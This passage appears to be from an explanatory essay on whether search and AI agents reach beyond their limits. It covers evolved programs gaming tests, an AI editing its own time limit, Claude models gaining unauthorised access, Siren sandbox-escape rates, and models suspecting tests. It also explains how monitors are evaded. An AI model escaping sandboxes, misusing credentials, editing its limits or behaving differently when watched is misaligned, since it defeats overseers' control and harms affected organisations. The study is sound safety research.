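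The argument also assumes that a machine can obtain more computing power, but even a narrow skill could be enough for that. Minsky's machine has to turn a planet into computers, which would take a great deal of engineering. A present-day model would have a much easier first step, because other people's computers already exist and accept commands over a network. A system that is excellent at programming but bad at everyday tasks might still be able to get into them.

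## Searches that reached the machine around them

Search programs far simpler than Claude have sometimes affected the computers and circuits around them. Many of the early cases come from *evolutionary search*, which generates many candidates, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. It makes no plans and needs no model of the machine it runs on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from researchers who saw them firsthand.

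### Evolved circuits and a very distant move

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, using a real chip whose internal connections a computer could rearrange. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperatures, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, because those parts had been influencing it through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

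In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similar surprise when trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. One result was instead a kind of radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

In both experiments, the circuits used their surroundings, as a sensor does, but their scores did not depend on changing anything there. The surroundings mattered only because the researchers tested every candidate on real hardware. In a simulation without neighbouring computers, the radio would have had nothing to amplify. The circuits didn't gain options either, since a design that depends on one room or one chip works in fewer places than an ordinary design.

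In 1997 an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

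Here a move was an actuator, because it affected another program's memory. Selection also favoured moves that crashed an opponent, since a crash counted as a win. But the network gained no memory of its own, and nothing in the search represented memory. If the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, the distant move would have been a wasted turn, and evolution would probably have eliminated it.

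A search can also exploit a flaw without reaching anything outside the computer. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake simulated aircraft landing on a carrier. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero, which earned a perfect score. This was a false success, like the invalid proofs that fooled a checker.

### Deleted files and a disabled gripper

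GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, evolves changes to the code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests compared each version's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files when it ran. The tests then gave perfect scores to it and the other versions, although their code was still broken.

The ability to delete files was an actuator, and the deletion raised the score. But it raised every candidate's score equally, so selection didn't favor the one that had caused it. An outside effect spreads by selection only if the candidates that cause it do better than those that don't. The deletion seems to have been an accident that disabled the selection process.

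In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. These programs avoided the limit without obtaining any more computing, so getting around a restriction is also different from gaining a resource.

In one experiment, a search gave a robot arm more options. The search was meant to find ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting that the arm could then only push the box. But the search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open. Once the gripper held the box, the arm could again carry it to a wide range of positions.

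This case comes closest in the collection to the gain in POWER that the theorems describe. But explaining it doesn't require averaging over unknown goals, because the researchers had made the number of reachable positions the goal of the search. Any movement that restored lost positions therefore scored well.

### A program that tried to extend its own time limit

Language models can write and edit code, which makes it much easier for a search to interfere with its own limits. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system in which a language model proposes machine-learning experiments, writes the code, runs it and writes up the results. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the model didn't make them faster but tried to extend the limit by editing code. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. In a third,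 it saved nearly a terabyte of intermediate results.

The model could act on the computer in all three cases, but only the longer time limit would have helped it finish. The many useless copies and the nearly full disk look like ordinary programming mistakes. Human programmers often raise a time limit when a job runs out of time, and a model trained on their code could have learned to do the same. It could do this without valuing time for its own sake or expecting to need it for later experiments.

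An edit of this kind works only if the model can change the limit. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent into a learned model, which only produces text, and a *runtime*, the ordinary software that turns the text into actions. The runtime builds the prompts, stores the memory, runs the tools and decides when to retry or stop. It also enforces permissions and maintains the *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes's division between mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds.

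By this account, the actuators are in the runtime. A model is close to a sealed search if its runtime only displays text to a reader, but it is an agent if the runtime executes that text as commands. A time limit that the runtime enforces and no tool can alter works like the fixed number of inspections in the small proof search. If the agent can edit the limit, the limit becomes part of the environment that its actions can change. Gwern expects people to keep adding connections such as code editors because they make agents more useful.

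The division also affects what information a model has about its limits. The runtime may block access to a folder, but the model has information about this rule only if the runtime includes it in the model's input text or refuses a request. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that small changes to this text can greatly change how an agent behaves, even when the task stays the same.

Training can shift some of the runtime's work into the model. Developers increasingly reward models for the final result of a long series of tool calls. A model trained this way can learn when to retry, when to stop and how to recover from errors. It can also learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. According to the paper, these checks remain valuable but can't substitute for a model that has taken on the intended goals and constraints.

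That seems right, though what a model has learned about getting around a limit matters only where the enforcement has a gap.

### Claude on other people's systems

Such gaps led to four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have, which is normal for such tests.

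Claude certainly had a way to act on the world, and it gained access to systems that nobody had meant to give it. But the test asked it to break into computers, and the instructions falsely described the ones it could reach as simulated. That false description is the simplest explanation, at least for how these runs began, though it leaves open whether a more careful model would have noticed the mistake and stopped.

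Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The fourth, from January 2026, was among the transcripts that search missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those runs probably offered no opportunity to cross a boundary, so four in 481 million is not a useful estimate of how often an agent would cross one.

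The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

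A wrongly connected cable can't explain this case. The loosely bounded task might explain part of it, since this kind of challenge rewards finding an unexpected way in. But the model stayed within the test's scope in the other 34 runs, so the setup didn't make the behaviour inevitable. Models from more than one company have had this problem. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

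In the Claude incidents, the agents gained access to systems rather than computing power for their own search. Minsky's machine takes over computers because it needs their computing power for its search. An agent in a hacking test enters a computer because the data it needs may be there. The access could later be useful for other things, but using it for the task at hand is not evidence that the agent tends to collect access in general.

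### Leaving something useful outside the sandbox

Incidents are a poor way to measure a tendency, because nobody controls how often an agent has the chance to act on it. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that deliberately gives Claude that chance. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it, such as a login credential, a file or an imitation of a web service. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Siren has 26 such sandboxes, all inside a second, hardened sandbox that protects real systems.

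Each sandbox has an easy-to-find flaw, so the test measures whether the agent will use a way out, not how well it can find one. Some prompts urge the agent to search everywhere or stress that the job is urgent, but none permits it to leave. Some tasks are impossible to finish inside the sandbox.

The results depend heavily on what one counts. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, which includes looking around and trying to get access. Far fewer of these cases led the models to use what was there, and fewer still led to misuse, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates of use from very similar tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November.

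| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Misused what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of scenarios, more than 1,800 for use and more than 1,700 for misuse. The last three models also share one published range for misuse, but the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large on either measure. These percentages don't measure the chance of an escape in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agent and switched off the released products' safeguards.

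Siren also gives good evidence about loosely worded tasks. The researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agent's instructions, including a rule to stop and report if the task needed access the agent didn't have. Clubic reports that the models then left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest ones left it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter.

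The newest models seem to have reached outside the sandbox mostly because they did not know where the boundary was or what to do when they met it. We would expect this if a model can take account of the runtime's rules only once they are in its text. This does not fully explain the behavior of Mythos 5, which had the rules and often broke them. In a typical case of misuse, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts the task ahead of security.

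Anthropic's monitoring of its models in use suggests a similar motive. In a document that discusses Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at an independent goal. During testing, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

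Taking a credential to finish a task is instrumental behaviour, and the same credential would help with many other tasks. Siren can't show whether an agent would also take a credential that was useless for the current task but might be useful later, because in every scenario what lies outside the boundary helps with the current task. Adding scenarios in which it doesn't help would distinguish an agent that is careless about boundaries from one that gathers access in advance.

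### How reward can favour reaching outside

Training can make a model more likely to exceed its limits even if no run involves a plan to gain resources. Suppose that a model in training happens to obtain extra time in 1% of its runs. It solves the task in 60% of the runs with extra time and 30% of the others. The developers keep the successful runs, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. If p is the share of runs with extra time before a round and p′ is the share afterwards, then

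p′/(1 − p′) = (0.6/0.3) × p/(1 − p).

The odds double with every round, so the share rises from 1% to about 7% after three rounds, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. Practical reinforcement learning methods adjust the model more gradually, but they also raise the share. The developers reward only solved tasks, but extra time becomes common because it is correlated with solving them.

Suppose that a monitor catches some of the runs with extra time, and the developers give those runs no reward. If it catches a quarter of them, the odds still grow by half in each round. If it catches half, the odds stay the same, and if it catches three quarters, they shrink by half. When the extra time is more valuable, the monitor has to catch a larger share of these runs to keep the odds from growing. If a task is impossible within the limit, every rewarded run exceeded the limit without getting caught, so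 an imperfect monitor leaves some reward for exceeding the limit.

This makes impossible tasks risky in training, unless developers also reward the agent for accurately reporting that a task can't be done. Giving an agent a way to report problems seems to help after training too. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and Clubic reports that the share of scenarios in which the models went outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points.

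Monitoring creates a further problem, which Charles Ofria ran into with evolving computer programs. His programs could run faster, and so copy themselves sooner, by performing certain tasks. To stop them from getting faster at copying, he had the system test each new mutant in isolation and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

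Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

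Selection favoured programs that gained more of one resource, computing speed, although the gain stayed within Ofria's simulated world. None of the programs could have planned this. The ones that slowed down during the test left more descendants. A training process for AI agents could do something similar if it rewarded runs that exceeded their limits, but only when a monitor failed to notice.

Evidence from Siren shows that training can also reduce this behaviour. Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had added training on respecting boundaries to its example data and to some of its reinforcement-learning tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), O'Rahilly said this added training could be a main reason for the improvement. The researchers have not established the cause, but the decline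 counts against the idea that rewarding results always makes agents more willing to break out.

### Whether the model knew it was a test

Another explanation for the improvement is that the newer models recognise the scenarios as tests. The possibility of a test came up in the written reasoning of the four newest models in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from suspecting a test or from training.

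A rough calculation suggests that the suspicion the newer models voiced does not fully explain their lower rates. Suppose a newer model never used anything outside when it voiced suspicion, and used something outside in 39% of the remaining scenarios, which was Mythos 5's overall rate. Even if it voiced suspicion in 67% of scenarios, it would use something outside in about 13% of all scenarios. The highest rate among the newer models in the table is 5.1%.

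The calculation rests on two uncertain assumptions: that a model which suspects a test will write this down, and that it doesn't mainly suspect the most tempting scenarios. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a separate audit in which Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
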